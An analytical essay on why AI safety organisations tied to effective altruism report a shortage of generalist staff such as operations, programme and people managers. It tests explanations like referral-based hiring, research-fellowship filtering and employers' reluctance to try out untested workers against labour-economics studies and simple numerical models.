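# Why AI Safety Organisations Linked to Effective Altruism Lack Generalist Staff: Hypotheses and Evidence

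## The roles in question and the shortage reported in them

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and organising that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Much of its non-profit side grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. People who lead these non-profits say they can hire researchers far more easily than generalists, the staff who run programmes, recruit, manage people, make grants and keep an organisation working. There are several competing explanations, but the evidence for all of them is recent and comes mostly from people with a stake in the answer.

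### Where the field got its people and its money

People wrote about AI safety before there were jobs in it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated artificial general intelligence as a threat to humanity's survival. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated this concern as five technical problems that machine-learning researchers could work on.

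80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that came out of effective altruism, estimates in its job-seekers' guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. They work in non-profits, in safety teams inside AI companies, and in public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Complaints about a shortage of generalists come mostly from the non-profits.

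Effective altruism gave those non-profits many of their early staff and much of their money. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. The movement also influenced how people in the field deal with one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, in which Ahmed and colleagues found close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Employers who rely on reputation have little basis for assessing applicants they don't know.

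80,000 Hours credits much of the field's growth to fieldbuilding, work that enlarges or improves the field, such as running courses, student groups and conferences, giving career advice, and making grants. Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, and over 60% of them named a specific fieldbuilding project among the most important influences on their choice of path. The figure warrants caution because Coefficient Giving funds such projects, and a survey of people who joined cannot show how many would have joined anyway or how many others were put off by a clumsy introduction.

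### What generalists do

In this literature, a generalist is anyone whose job is something other than research. The label covers operations staff, programme and people managers, recruiters, fieldbuilders, grantmakers, chiefs of staff and directors. It is still used, although it is a poor label because, as critics have pointed out, recruiting and running a conference for several hundred people are both specialisms.

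People in the field also divide operations into hard and soft. Hard operations means finance, law, payroll and HR, where an organisation can bring in an outside specialist with no knowledge of AI risk. Soft operations means work like programme management and talent management, which employers say requires knowledge of the field. In a small organisation, one person may do both. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes a chief operating officer as someone who helps to set strategy and then builds the systems for hiring, pay and management that carry it out, but who in a small team may also end up running the events.

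Research management is one example of soft operations. MATS is a training programme that pairs new researchers, called scholars, with experienced mentors and gives each scholar a research manager. *About my Job* describes one manager's work at MATS in London in 2025. Each week the manager met each scholar for about half an hour to discuss progress, well-being and the next experiments. Follow-up took roughly another hour per scholar, unevenly spread, and involved tasks such as commenting on a draft, writing meeting notes for the mentor, helping with a grant application or tracking down a missing reimbursement. The manager also planned talks and socials, set up a catering system, looked for a new office and coached other research managers. By the end, direct work with scholars took up less than half of the manager's time. The manager had spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance,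 and found that a deep technical grasp of a scholar's project was not always necessary.

Days at a smaller organisation are more scattered. *Operations in AI Safety* is a first-hand account by the programme and operations manager at Catalyze Impact, which helps people found AI safety organisations. The job has no standard week. Before a deadline, the manager interviews applicants, deals with the venue, writes the participants' handbook and processes payments. At quieter times, the manager automates the applicant database, redesigns the feedback surveys and sees to data protection. The manager advises planning work for at most 80% of one's capacity, because things will go wrong and extra tasks will turn up.

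For jobs like these, employers look for two qualities that are hard to judge from a CV. Mission alignment, which some writers call value alignment, is a candidate's commitment to reducing the risks of advanced AI, as the employer judges it. Context is accumulated knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations and people. Someone can have plenty of one and little of the other. For example, a civil servant who is deeply committed to reducing AI risk but has never heard of MATS is aligned but lacks context.

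80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers ask for both in senior hires. Leaders who think humanity could go extinct within ten years will budget and take risks in ways that make no sense to an ordinary charity manager, and their deputies have to understand why. Small teams that run on trust work better when everyone believes in the mission. Existing staff also feel too busy to spend months teaching a newcomer. These reasons are reasonable, but they don't establish how much context is enough, and the advice on that varies with the job. *Operations in AI Safety* recommends some background reading but says that an operations worker need only "vaguely understand" what the organisation does, whereas 80,000 Hours wants anyone helping to run an organisation to have deep knowledge.

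### Two ways in

A talent pipeline is the sequence of courses, fellowships, first jobs and contacts through which people enter and advance in a field. A fellowship here is a selective training programme, usually paid and lasting weeks or months, that provides mentoring and later serves as a credential.

Aspiring AI safety researchers have a clear series of steps to follow. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety, and ARENA teaches the machine-learning engineering that technical research requires. SPAR places people on a research project under a mentor, and MATS offers a more intensive and prestigious version of the same thing. After that comes a junior research post and, for some, a senior one. Many people skip a step, and many more fail to get past one because the better programmes reject nearly all applicants. Still, students can see what the next step is, and most steps give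 them something an employer can assess, such as a paper or a mentor's reference.

Generalists usually start by running a good student group and then hope that a fieldbuilding organisation offers them a job, with no agreed step in between. Even among participants in the Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains people to build AI safety groups at universities, most have so far gone on to pursue research roles, according to 80,000 Hours, though their experience would suit them to fieldbuilding.

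Other people take a less direct route into these roles. The manager at Catalyze Impact, who had run a university theatre building and supported 370 student groups in Edinburgh, heard about the job at an effective altruism conference after many rejections from other AI safety jobs. Some organisations promote their junior staff instead of hiring from outside. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the leadership on questions of strategy. Such a preference favours people who have already worked, trained or been active in AI safety or effective altruism over those whose management experience, however long, is from elsewhere.

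### Many applicants, few of them qualified

The present discussion began in April 2026, when staff of Kairos, which runs SPAR and Pathfinder, and of Constellation, a fieldbuilding organisation with a shared workspace in Berkeley, argued that the field's biggest talent gap had shifted from researchers to generalists. They said that a research posting attracts dozens of qualified applicants, whereas a non-research posting can attract hundreds of applicants, of whom often only 0 to 5 meet the core requirements of strong mission alignment, meaningful context and general competence.

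The figure rests on experience and anecdote from the authors' two years of running talent programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior people. They did not name the organisations behind the numbers or publish a count from any hiring round. The comparison is imprecise, because the research and non-research postings came from partly different sets of employers. The authors also had a stake in the claim. The same announcement launched their Generator Residency, a programme for training generalists, and Kairos later raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving and advertised ten jobs of its own, including generalist posts. The claim may still be true, since people who hire for a living may well be the first to notice a shortage.

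80,000 Hours reports a similar case at IAPS, a think tank that works on AI policy. IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but at the same time heard from only a few qualified people for the job of helping to run the fellowship. These concrete numbers from a single employer are better evidence than a general impression. They are not wholly independent evidence, since a co-founder of Kairos commented on a draft of the guide that includes them.

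Combining a few requirements can easily produce a tiny shortlist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 people apply and one in five meets each of the three requirements, independently of the others. About 2 people would then meet all three (300 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the employer drops the requirement for context, expecting a good hire to pick it up at work, the number rises to 12 (300 × 0.2 × 0.2). In reality the traits go together, since someone who worries about AI risk tends to read about it, so the first figure would be somewhat higher. But the size of the shortlist still depends heavily on the employer's guess about what people can learn after they start, and employers' guesses differ.

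Kairos reports that SPAR, its research programme, drew 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before. Many more of them seemed weak, though the number of strong ones had also grown. If applications for generalist jobs have grown in the same way, "hundreds of applicants" is poor evidence of how many serious candidates there are.

### Four things that a thin pipeline can mean

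People who say that the pipeline for generalists is thin may mean that too few people apply, that too few applicants are qualified, that there are too few places to train, or that there are too few openings for beginners. Writers on the subject switch between these meanings, and each problem needs its own explanation.

Jobs that attract hundreds of applications may still lack able applicants, because those people may have gone into research instead. Leaders across the field told 80,000 Hours that many qualified people don't apply for fieldbuilding jobs, and one expert found good programme managers much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested. Candidates may prefer research because it brings more recognition and looks better on a CV outside the field. The median technical job also pays more than the median fieldbuilding job.

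When the shortage is of qualified applicants, people want the jobs but employers reject them. 80,000 Hours describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which recruiters ask for proof of good strategic judgement in AI safety work, but people outside the field have few ways to produce it. An explanation has to show either why so few people acquire what employers ask for or why employers overlook competence in an unfamiliar form. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how rejected candidates would have done in the job, which employers rarely find out.

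Training places are easier to count. Kairos and Constellation expected at least 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows of other kinds. The size of this gap is a reason to ask why the funders of training built so many programmes for researchers and so few for other staff.

In February 2026, Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied to *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum post about strong candidates who cannot find work. He wrote that applicants with great credentials often lack the context or particular skills for the role, but that a need for more people doesn't necessarily mean organisations have the management capacity to absorb them. Employers struggle most to fill senior posts, such as chief operating officer and director of operations, and a three-month course can't prepare a graduate for those. If the shortage is of entry-level jobs,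 the explanation has to do with the organisations' small size, their managers' limited time and the damage a bad hire does.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and fixing one problem can make another worse. If a funder doubles the number of training places but organisations create no more junior posts, the main result will be more people competing for the same jobs.

### The candidate explanations

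Four causes come up repeatedly. Hiring through personal networks may favour insiders and leave capable outsiders with no way to show what they can do. Newcomers may stay untested because whoever tries them out pays the whole cost, while any organisation in the field can hire the ones who turn out well. The culture of the early years, when the field was small and people in it valued research above all, may still influence whom employers recognise as promising. The structure of funding may also have directed money towards training researchers rather than the people who run things.

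Two other views imply that much less is wrong. The first is that employers select soundly and find few qualified applicants because the jobs need commitment, context and competence together, and few people have all three. The second is that the shortage will correct itself as the field grows and attracts more experienced people. Kairos has reported a major shift of fieldbuilding effort towards generalists since April 2026. MATS has opened a track for founders and fieldbuilders. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the first cohort of the Generator Residency, which brought 27 people to Berkeley. It is debatable whether these changes count as self-correction, since people who believed in the shortage deliberately brought them about.

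## Theory of hiring through personal contacts and research fellowships

Most employers fill some of their jobs by asking their staff whom they know. In a large survey of European households, between 25% and 40% of respondents in most countries had heard about their current job through informal contacts. AI safety non-profits seem to rely on contacts more heavily, since people who hire for them describe a personal connection as the usual way into a generalist job. According to the network explanation of the shortage, employers hire people their staff know, staff mostly know people like themselves, and so nobody thinks of a capable administrator who has never met anyone in the field when a job opens.

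Employers have good reasons to use referrals, which are not simply favouritism, so there is no obvious remedy. Any argument against the practice has to address those reasons.

### What contacts are good for

The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) that acquaintances help people find work more than close friends do. Close friends tend to know one another and hear about the same jobs, while acquaintances spend time with different people and hear about other jobs.

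Later studies of large social networks seemed to contradict him, because people more often followed close friends than acquaintances into a job. That comparison could easily mislead, since two close friends may end up at the same firm because they trained together and have the same skills, even if neither helped the other.

*A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties*, which MIT News covered in September 2022, got around this problem with an experiment. Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn and four colleagues analysed tests the company ran between 2015 and 2019 on the feature that suggests new connections to members. LinkedIn randomly assigned over 20 million people to versions of the feature, some of which produced more connections to near-strangers and some more connections to people with many mutual contacts. The researchers counted a connection as leading to a job if one member joined the other's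 employer at least a year after the two connected and at least a year after the other first reported working there.

Each extra mutual contact made a job move more likely up to about ten, after which the chance fell. When the researchers measured closeness by how often two people exchanged messages, the connections who messaged least helped most. A simple correlation in the same data still linked close ties to more job moves, which suggests that the earlier studies had confused the effect of friendship with that of similarity. The effect of any one connection was small, with well under a 1% chance of a job move. Two of the five authors had a financial interest in Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn.

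AI safety is a small, close-knit field, and two people who work in it in Berkeley may well have far more than ten contacts in common. If the LinkedIn result carries over, employers there would learn more by asking people they know less well than by asking close colleagues. The manager at Catalyze Impact who heard about the job at a conference got in through one of these looser contacts. But the result is of little help to someone who has no contacts at all, and the experiment measured only whether people found jobs, not whether they were good at them.

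In *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes*, Montgomery (1991) models hiring through referrals on the assumption that able workers tend to know other able workers. Firms can't observe an applicant's ability, but they know how able their own staff are, so they treat a referral from a strong employee as evidence that the applicant is able too. Firms compete for these applicants and pay them more. Workers without such referrals look for jobs in an open market, where employers offer less because the average worker is less able. Economists call this a lemons effect, by analogy with used-car buyers who offer less because they suspect that the cars for sale are defective.

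Montgomery's model fits AI safety rather well if we replace ability with mission alignment, and it doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. Employers say they can't judge commitment from a CV. But committed people tend to know other committed people, so a referral gives employers some evidence of commitment. I expect a referral to be much weaker evidence of management ability if it comes from a researcher whose friends are mostly researchers.

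Hensvik and Skans (2013), in *Social networks employee selection and labor market outcomes*, tested Montgomery's predictions on Swedish data and found evidence for the basic mechanism. Able employees were more likely to have links to the people their firms hired, and the linked recruits had higher ability scores but less schooling than other recruits. So firms were using contacts to find people whose strengths didn't show in their formal qualifications. Referrals could in principle help AI safety organisations find generalists with unusual CVs in the same way, provided that somebody inside knows them.

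Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, used personnel data from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get an offer and more likely to accept it, although their skills looked similar to other applicants'. Once hired, they were about as productive as their colleagues on most measures, but referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents.

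The best experimental evidence comes from a grocery chain, where Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programmes in randomly chosen stores. Staff turnover fell by 15% and labour costs fell significantly. Referred workers stayed longer than others, but most of the drop in turnover came from workers whom nobody had referred, who also stayed longer in stores with a programme. The best-supported explanation was that staff liked having a say in hiring. Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality.

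That result suggests that some of the benefit of referrals doesn't depend on hiring friends. An AI safety organisation could involve its staff in writing the work test and interviewing the finalists, and still take applicants from anywhere. It's unclear whether this would work, because none of these studies followed chiefs of staff or programme managers at small non-profits, where one bad hire does far more damage than in a supermarket.

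### How an early advantage lasts

Hiring through referrals can suit each employer and still leave a field worse off. Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020) show this in *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, using a model of two groups with the same range of ability but different shares of the jobs. They had groups such as races or the sexes in mind, but the two groups can also be read as insiders and outsiders.

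Each firm has one worker who is about to retire and who recommends one person from the next generation, usually from the worker's own group. The firm learns how good that person would be, then either makes them an offer or hires one person at random from a pool. The pool contains people whom nobody recommended and people whom other firms have turned down. A rational firm hires the recommended person if they are better than the pool's average.

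Insiders therefore get two chances at a job, while most outsiders get one. This also wastes talent. If three employees at three firms all recommend the same insider, two of those recommendations are redundant, and an able outsider is overlooked. Bolte and colleagues prove that when people recommend only members of their own group, total output falls as employment becomes more unequal between groups.

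The model has another consequence that I think matters more for AI safety. Employed insiders are better, on average, than employed outsiders, even though the two groups are equally able overall, because firms vetted more of the insiders before hiring them. A manager who compared the two would reasonably conclude that insiders make better staff, but would be wrong about outsiders as a group. AI safety employers may therefore be honest when they say that their outsider hires have disappointed them, yet their experience may be a poor guide to the applicants they never tried.

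In the model, the imbalance fades if each group gets its fair share of recommendations once employment is equal. This can take many generations of workers if people strongly favour their own group. The imbalance may never fade if people have to invest in becoming qualified before they know whether anyone will recommend them. In an example from Bolte and colleagues, an investment has a 90% chance of raising a worker's value from 0 to 1. The groups end up equal when the investment costs 0.01, but when it costs 0.075, the disadvantaged group never invests and the gap is permanent. For a would-be AI safety generalist, the investment might be several months of unpaid courses, reading and conferences.

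They also examine remedies. If employers can see which people in the pool have never had a referral, they will choose those people over candidates whom another firm has rejected, which raises both the disadvantaged group's employment and total output. A small one-off increase in that group's employment generally helps the group in every later period too, because the new employees recommend others. Larger increases can backfire for a time, because more referrals leave more rejected candidates in the pool. Firms then become less willing to hire from it, which hurts the people who depend on it.

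All of this assumes that the groups are equally able, and people in AI safety disagree about whether they are. If someone without context does the job worse, an employer who selects the best candidates may end up with the same staff as one who just hires friends.

### A toy model of insiders and outsiders

A simpler model shows how fast the mix of staff might change. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that outsiders make up a share *s* of current staff, and that a share *r* of new hires come through referrals. With probability *h*, a referral is the same type of person as the one who made it, insider or outsider. The remaining hires come through open applications, and a share *q* of those are outsiders. The outsider share of new hires is then:

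*r*[*hs* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*)] + (1 − *r*)*q*

Inside the square brackets, *hs* stands for outsiders who recommend outsiders, and (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*) for insiders who recommend outsiders.

In a hypothetical field where 5% of staff are outsiders, 80% of hires come through referrals, 90% of referrals resemble the referrer, and 30% of open hires are outsiders, about 17% of new hires are outsiders (0.8 × (0.045 + 0.095) + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.172). That is low, but it is more than three times their share of existing staff, so their share of staff rises. It stops rising when it equals their share of new hires, at about 39% (0.14 / 0.36).

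In this model, referrals delay change but do not prevent it. How long they delay it depends on how many people the field hires each year compared with how many it already has.

| Hiring pattern | Outsider share after 5 years, from 5% | Years to get halfway to 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant size, 10% of staff replaced each year | 11% | about 19 |
| Grows 25% a year, nobody leaves | 16% | about 9 |
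| Doubles every year, nobody leaves | 26% | about 3.5 |

80,000 Hours estimates that AI safety grew from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, which is roughly 45% a year if "a few dozen" means 50. In the toy model, a field that started with 5% outsiders and grew at that rate would have about 26% outsiders after eight years. If a count of staff found a much smaller share, at least one of the model's invented numbers must be too favourable to outsiders.

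The model assumes that insiders recommend an outsider one time in ten, and that outsiders recommend an insider equally often. This pulls the mix towards half and half, which is why the long-run share of 39% is higher than the 30% among open hires. Real referrals are probably less even, because an insider may almost never think of an outsider, while an outsider who has spent two years in the field will have made plenty of insider friends.

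Suppose instead that insiders recommend an outsider 2% of the time and outsiders do so half the time, with everything else as before. About 10% of new hires are then outsiders, and their long-run share of the field is only 12%. The field still changes, but not by much, and faster growth would only make their share reach 12% sooner.

### Whether the pattern corrects itself

People who hire in the field disagree about whether this reliance on personal contacts and research fellowships will last. Some think the networks reinforce themselves because insiders recruit other insiders. They also say that the effective altruism programmes that once gave newcomers a recognisable credential now count for less, and that nothing reliable has replaced them. Others think the problem arises because the field is young. They expect AI safety to attract older and more experienced people from a wider range of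 backgrounds as it becomes better known, and they say it has already moved some way beyond effective altruism.

If hiring habits stay fixed, outsiders' share rises in both versions of the toy model, as the optimists expect. The model gives some support to the pessimists' view of how fast and how far it rises. For the pattern to reinforce itself so strongly that outsiders' share falls, the way people hire or apply has to get worse.

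Language models have made it easy to send a polished application, so employers get more of them and learn less from each. An employer who stops trusting written applications may hire more through friends. If the share of hires made through referrals in the uneven version rises from 80% to 95%, the long-run outsider share drops from 12% to about 6%. Outsiders might also give up, as the disadvantaged group does in Bolte and colleagues' example. If referrals stay at 80% but outsiders fall from 30% of open hires to 5%, their long-run share is about 4%, below their starting share.

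Growth could also improve hiring habits, because an organisation that needs thirty people rather than two will run out of personal contacts and have to advertise. This is the most plausible route to self-correction I can see, but it works only if organisations grow faster than their staff's circle of acquaintances. If the field instead grows by adding dozens of four-person organisations, hiring habits might never improve, because every founder can fill four posts from a contact list.

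Showing that the field is becoming more open to outsiders, and not just larger, would require evidence that referrals are a falling share of hires, or that outsiders are a rising share of the people who enter by other routes.

### Research fellowships and the people they select

Referrals alone can't explain why non-profits find researchers so much more easily than generalists. The models above don't distinguish research jobs from operations jobs, so an unknown machine-learning engineer should have as much trouble getting hired as an unknown office manager. According to the network account, the difference is that the engineer can become known by completing a research fellowship.

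Research fellowships get easier to run as they accumulate graduates. Some alumni return as mentors, while others start hiring and know from experience what a place on the programme is worth. Funders can look at the papers earlier fellows wrote and feel reasonably confident about paying for another round. The first fellowship for operations staff would have no alumni to teach it and no earlier work to show funders, and employers wouldn't know what its certificate meant. A funder could therefore believe that generalists are scarcer than researchers and still consider the next research programme the safer grant.

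In August 2025, Chris Clay argued that research fellowships now shape the field's workforce, including staff who do no research. Clay had completed Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who haven't yet started university, and had then spent six months applying unsuccessfully to other programmes. Clay based the argument on about 30 hours of research and on conversations with people in the field, and reported confidence in it ranging from medium to fairly low.

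The theory starts with research fellowships, which accept fewer than 5% of applicants, so successful applicants have to be very good at research and keen to make a career of it. People who get in are more likely to stay in AI safety. Some of them later move into policy, advocacy or running organisations, where they use what Clay calls a secondary skillset. Someone at the 94th percentile for research gets rejected everywhere and may leave the field, though they might have been at the 99th percentile for government work.

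How much talent such a filter would lose depends on how closely research ability and management ability are correlated, which nobody seems to have measured for this field. Suppose that both abilities follow a bell curve and have a modest correlation of 0.3. People in the top 5% for research are on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean in research ability. In management ability, they would average 0.3 × 2.06, or 0.62 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 73rd percentile.

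Among 1,000 applicants, fifty would be in the top 5% for research and fifty in the top 5% for management, but only about seven would be in both groups. A fellowship that perfectly selected the best fifty researchers would therefore turn away about 43 of the best fifty managers. If the correlation between research and management ability were 0.6, the average fellow would be at about the 89th percentile for management, and Clay's complaint would be much weaker.

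Even at 0.3, though, an employer who could pick the single best manager from those fifty fellows would usually get somebody in the top 1%. But that person probably wants to do research, having just beaten hundreds of people for the chance to do it. The filter does little harm if the field needs one research fellow in fifty to become a manager and the right one agrees, but much more if the field needs ten in fifty.

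Clay also thinks that the programmes shape newcomers' ambitions. If nearly every visible route into AI safety leads through a research fellowship, ambitious people will keep applying for them. Thousands apply each year, but very few write to organisations to offer other kinds of help. This seems right to me, although it is also easier to find an application form than an organisation that would welcome an unsolicited email.

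The most contested part of the argument concerns credentials. Clay imagines two applicants for a senior job managing people. Applicant A went through MATS, became a researcher and was promoted to research manager. Applicant B took an MBA at a competitive business school, managed people at a technology company, discovered AI safety in mid-career and started a local group in their spare time. Clay says many employers would regard A as more committed to the mission, even though MATS is just an ordinary step in a research career.

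An experienced manager who replied to Clay would have picked A, but for a different reason. In the manager's experience, a technical person can learn to manage people adequately, but B couldn't learn enough about the technical work to set a research team's priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and described an attempt to teach mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out. These are good reasons to put a technical person in charge of a technical team, but much weaker reasons to put one in charge of recruitment, events or finance. In the example, Clay doesn't say what B would be managing.

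The same manager doubted that employers care as much about alignment as applicants believe, and had hired at least four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either A or B. But the manager conceded to Clay that employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. Two or three of those four successful hires might not have got through if the person reading their CVs hadn't happened to recognise what was impressive about them. One manager's recollection of four people is slight evidence, but it comes from someone arguing the other side, and it describes the failure that the network explanation predicts.

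Economic theory gives some reason to doubt that a respected credential for generalists would fix this. Casella and Hanaki, in *Information channels in labor markets*, started from Montgomery's model and let workers without contacts pay for a signal of their high ability. They expected that this might reduce firms' reliance on referrals, but found referral hiring remarkably resilient. A new fellowship may still help its graduates a good deal, but perhaps mainly because they spend three months meeting people who hire.

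### What the network explanation predicts

An employer could test whether personal contacts keep good people out by running an open round, removing names and employment histories from the work tests, and asking someone outside the organisation to mark them. If contacts do keep good people out, more outsiders should reach the shortlist than in an ordinary round. If no more did, that would count against the theory, but only if the work test was fair. A task that asks for a memo on the field's strategic priorities will favour insiders even when their names are hidden.

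Performance after hiring would be better evidence. Several organisations could hire outsiders and insiders with similar scores, give them the same induction and compare their performance a year later. If the outsiders did clearly worse, employers would be right to prefer people they know. If they did equally well, excluding so many outsiders would be hard to defend. Comparing existing staff wouldn't work because of the vetting problem Bolte and colleagues describe.

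Hiring records could test the explanation with less effort. If it is right, organisations that have hired one outsider should then hire more through that person's contacts. Fast-growing organisations should hire a larger share of their staff from outside than slow-growing ones, because they run out of personal contacts sooner. And if Clay is right about the filter, former research fellows should hold a large share of the non-research jobs, including jobs that rarely use their research training.

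The theory also has to explain why employers say generalist posts are hard to fill. If employers only wanted people they knew, well-connected insiders should fill these posts quickly. One possible reason they don't, based on Clay's filter, is that most insiders trained for research and want to do it. That answer would fail if many insiders with solid operations experience and good references applied for these jobs and still couldn't get one. A lack of contacts couldn't explain their difficulty, so one would have to look instead at how many jobs there are and who is willing to pay for a beginner's first year.

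## Theory and experiments on who trains untested workers

Besides paying a beginner's salary in the first year, an employer needs someone senior to explain the work, check it and redo some of it. It may take months to find out whether the beginner can do the job. If the beginner turns out well, they can take their new skills and a good reference to any other organisation in the field. So an employer may turn away a newcomer who would be worth trying out for the field as a whole, even when the employer has nothing against strangers and judges the newcomer's chances correctly.

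### Who pays for training

The standard analysis, in the economist Gary Becker's chapter *Investment in Human Capital* (1994, first published in 1962), separates general training from specific training. General training is useful in many firms, as when a hospital trains a doctor whom other hospitals could employ. Specific training raises a worker's output more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere, as when a new employee learns how that firm runs.

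In a competitive labour market, a firm that pays for general training can't get its money back, because rivals will offer the more productive worker a higher wage and the firm has to match it. Becker concluded that trainees pay instead, by accepting less than they could earn elsewhere while they learn. In his notation, the trainee's wage is *W* = *MP′* − *C*, where *MP′* is what the trainee could produce without stopping to learn and *C* is the cost of training, including the lost output. When training is partly specific to the firm, the two sides share the cost, because each loses something if the other ends the job. The wage is then *MP′* − (1 − *a*)*C*, where *a* is the share of the return that the firm keeps.

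Becker thought this answered the old complaint that firms won't train people because rivals poach them, since poaching hurts only a firm that paid for the training. His example of such an employer was the US military, which paid for much of its recruits' training but paid skilled people less than civilian employers offered. It found recruits for skilled jobs fairly easily, but the more useful their skills were in civilian life, the less likely they were to re-enlist. At the time, well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

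A small non-profit that trains a programme manager on full pay and then loses them to a richer organisation is in the same position, but doesn't have a defence budget. Much of what the programme manager learns, such as who does what in the field, is useful to dozens of AI safety organisations, though some of it, such as how their employer handles visa paperwork, is useful only there.

Finding out how good a worker is also counts as an investment. Becker pointed out that this investment is specific to the firm only if the firm can keep the knowledge from other employers. AI safety employers ask one another for references, so they can't keep it private for long.

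Becker's solution also requires trainees who can afford to pay for their training. He acknowledged that workers may have trouble financing it, and preferred loans and subsidies as a remedy. An aspiring generalist with savings could offer to work for very little, but many people couldn't. Even free labour may not make up for the damage if an untested worker botches a conference.

In practice, firms pay for some general training. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, explain this by labour market frictions that compress wages. If training adds more to a worker's output than to the wage they could get elsewhere, the employer keeps the difference. This could apply to non-profits that pay good and average programme managers much the same. It would give them some reason to train, but the benefit they keep may not cover the cost of the trainees who fail.

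### Why employers keep choosing known people

A first job can benefit other employers by revealing a worker's talent as well as by providing training. In the model in *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö 2009), the whole industry sees how talented a worker is after their first job. Because workers can't commit to staying at a fixed wage or finance their own trial, firms bid too much for people already in the industry and try too few new ones. The industry ends up with many mediocre workers, who are better than the average newcomer but not good enough to justify keeping newcomers out.

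An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that newcomers' talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that one year in the job reveals it, and that anyone worth keeping works for nine more years. The average newcomer scores 50, so employers prefer anyone with a known score above 50. They have no reason to hire newcomers in the hope of finding a 95, because the next year a proven 95's wage will rise to match their extra value.

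With a cut-off of 50, half of all newcomers stay. Each newcomer then accounts for an average of 5.5 years of work (1 + 9 × 0.5), and the average talent across all jobs is about 70:

(50 + 4.5 × 75) / 5.5 = 70.5

The industry would do best with a cut-off of 76. Newcomers would fill about 32% of jobs instead of 18%, and only 24% of them would stay, but those who stayed would be so much better that average talent would still rise to 76. It makes sense for any one employer to choose an employee with a known score of 60, but the industry would gain if the job went to somebody untested.

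In AI safety, a worker who proves to be a star may leave their first employer to join a bigger organisation or found a new one, rather than demand a huge salary. Autor (2026), in *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of MIT lecture slides, asks how much of the scarcity of talent is intrinsic and how much comes from a failure to discover it. The same question applies to generalist jobs, for which employers report only a handful of qualified applicants.

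Peeters, Szymanski and Terviö (2022), in *The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market*, tested the theory on four decades of football managers' results. In more than a fifth of the cases where clubs hired an experienced manager, that manager's record was worse than the average ability of recent novices. Around 40% of experienced hires fell below the cut-off that would have maximised average ability in the long run. Replacing them with novices would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations.

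Football clubs often hired managers known to be worse than the average newcomer, which no employer in the invented example would do. Peeters and his co-authors attribute this to a shortage of money. According to an earlier version of the study, *The inefficient advantage of experience in the market for football managers*, firms avoid promising beginners when an extremely poor hire may bankrupt them. A club facing relegation may prefer a manager it knows to be mediocre, as Peeters explained in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Are coaches of top-tier football clubs actually mediocre?* A non-profit with six months of money left might reason the same way. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a football manager's results are public every week and there is no similar public record for operations managers.

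### Hiring people at random

Football records can't show how novices whom nobody hired would have done if someone had hired them. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested this with an experiment on oDesk (now Upwork), an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for small jobs and leave public ratings. From 3,767 applicants for a data-entry job of up to ten hours, she hired 952 at random and used the rest as a control group.

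Pallais also varied how much later employers could see about the workers. She gave some a coarse public evaluation with little beyond a score, and others a detailed one that included facts such as their typing speed and accuracy.

Novices whom Pallais hired later got more work and earned more than novices in the control group. The ten hours of typing may have taught them something, but detailed evaluations improved workers' later employment compared with coarse ones, even though both groups had done the same job. In the working-paper version, detailed evaluations raised the later earnings of productive workers and lowered those of unproductive ones. Practice can't explain that pattern, but one would expect it if employers were learning whom to hire.

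Pallais had hired enough people to check, by looking at the whole market, whether her workers had only taken jobs from other freelancers. Total employment rose and average wages fell, as one would expect when the supply of workers with proven ability grows. Under assumptions she considered plausible, the benefits to the market exceeded the cost of the experiment, so she concluded that employers were hiring too few novices. No single employer had tried these workers out, because anyone could use the resulting public rating.

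An employer can count a data-entry typist's errors within hours. It may take a year to see whether a programme manager chose good fellows, and even then the manager's colleagues may disagree. If good programme managers are harder to recognise, credible information about them should be worth more than a typist's rating. But it would also cost far more to produce, and a reference from one boss is less reliable than a count of typing errors.

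Bad hires also did little damage in Pallais's experiment. If a freelancer typed badly, Pallais lost a few dollars and some data. The experiment is good evidence that employers can undervalue a first trial when its results are public. It can't show that trials of programme managers would be worthwhile, since that depends on how much damage bad managers do.

### The cost of a failed hire

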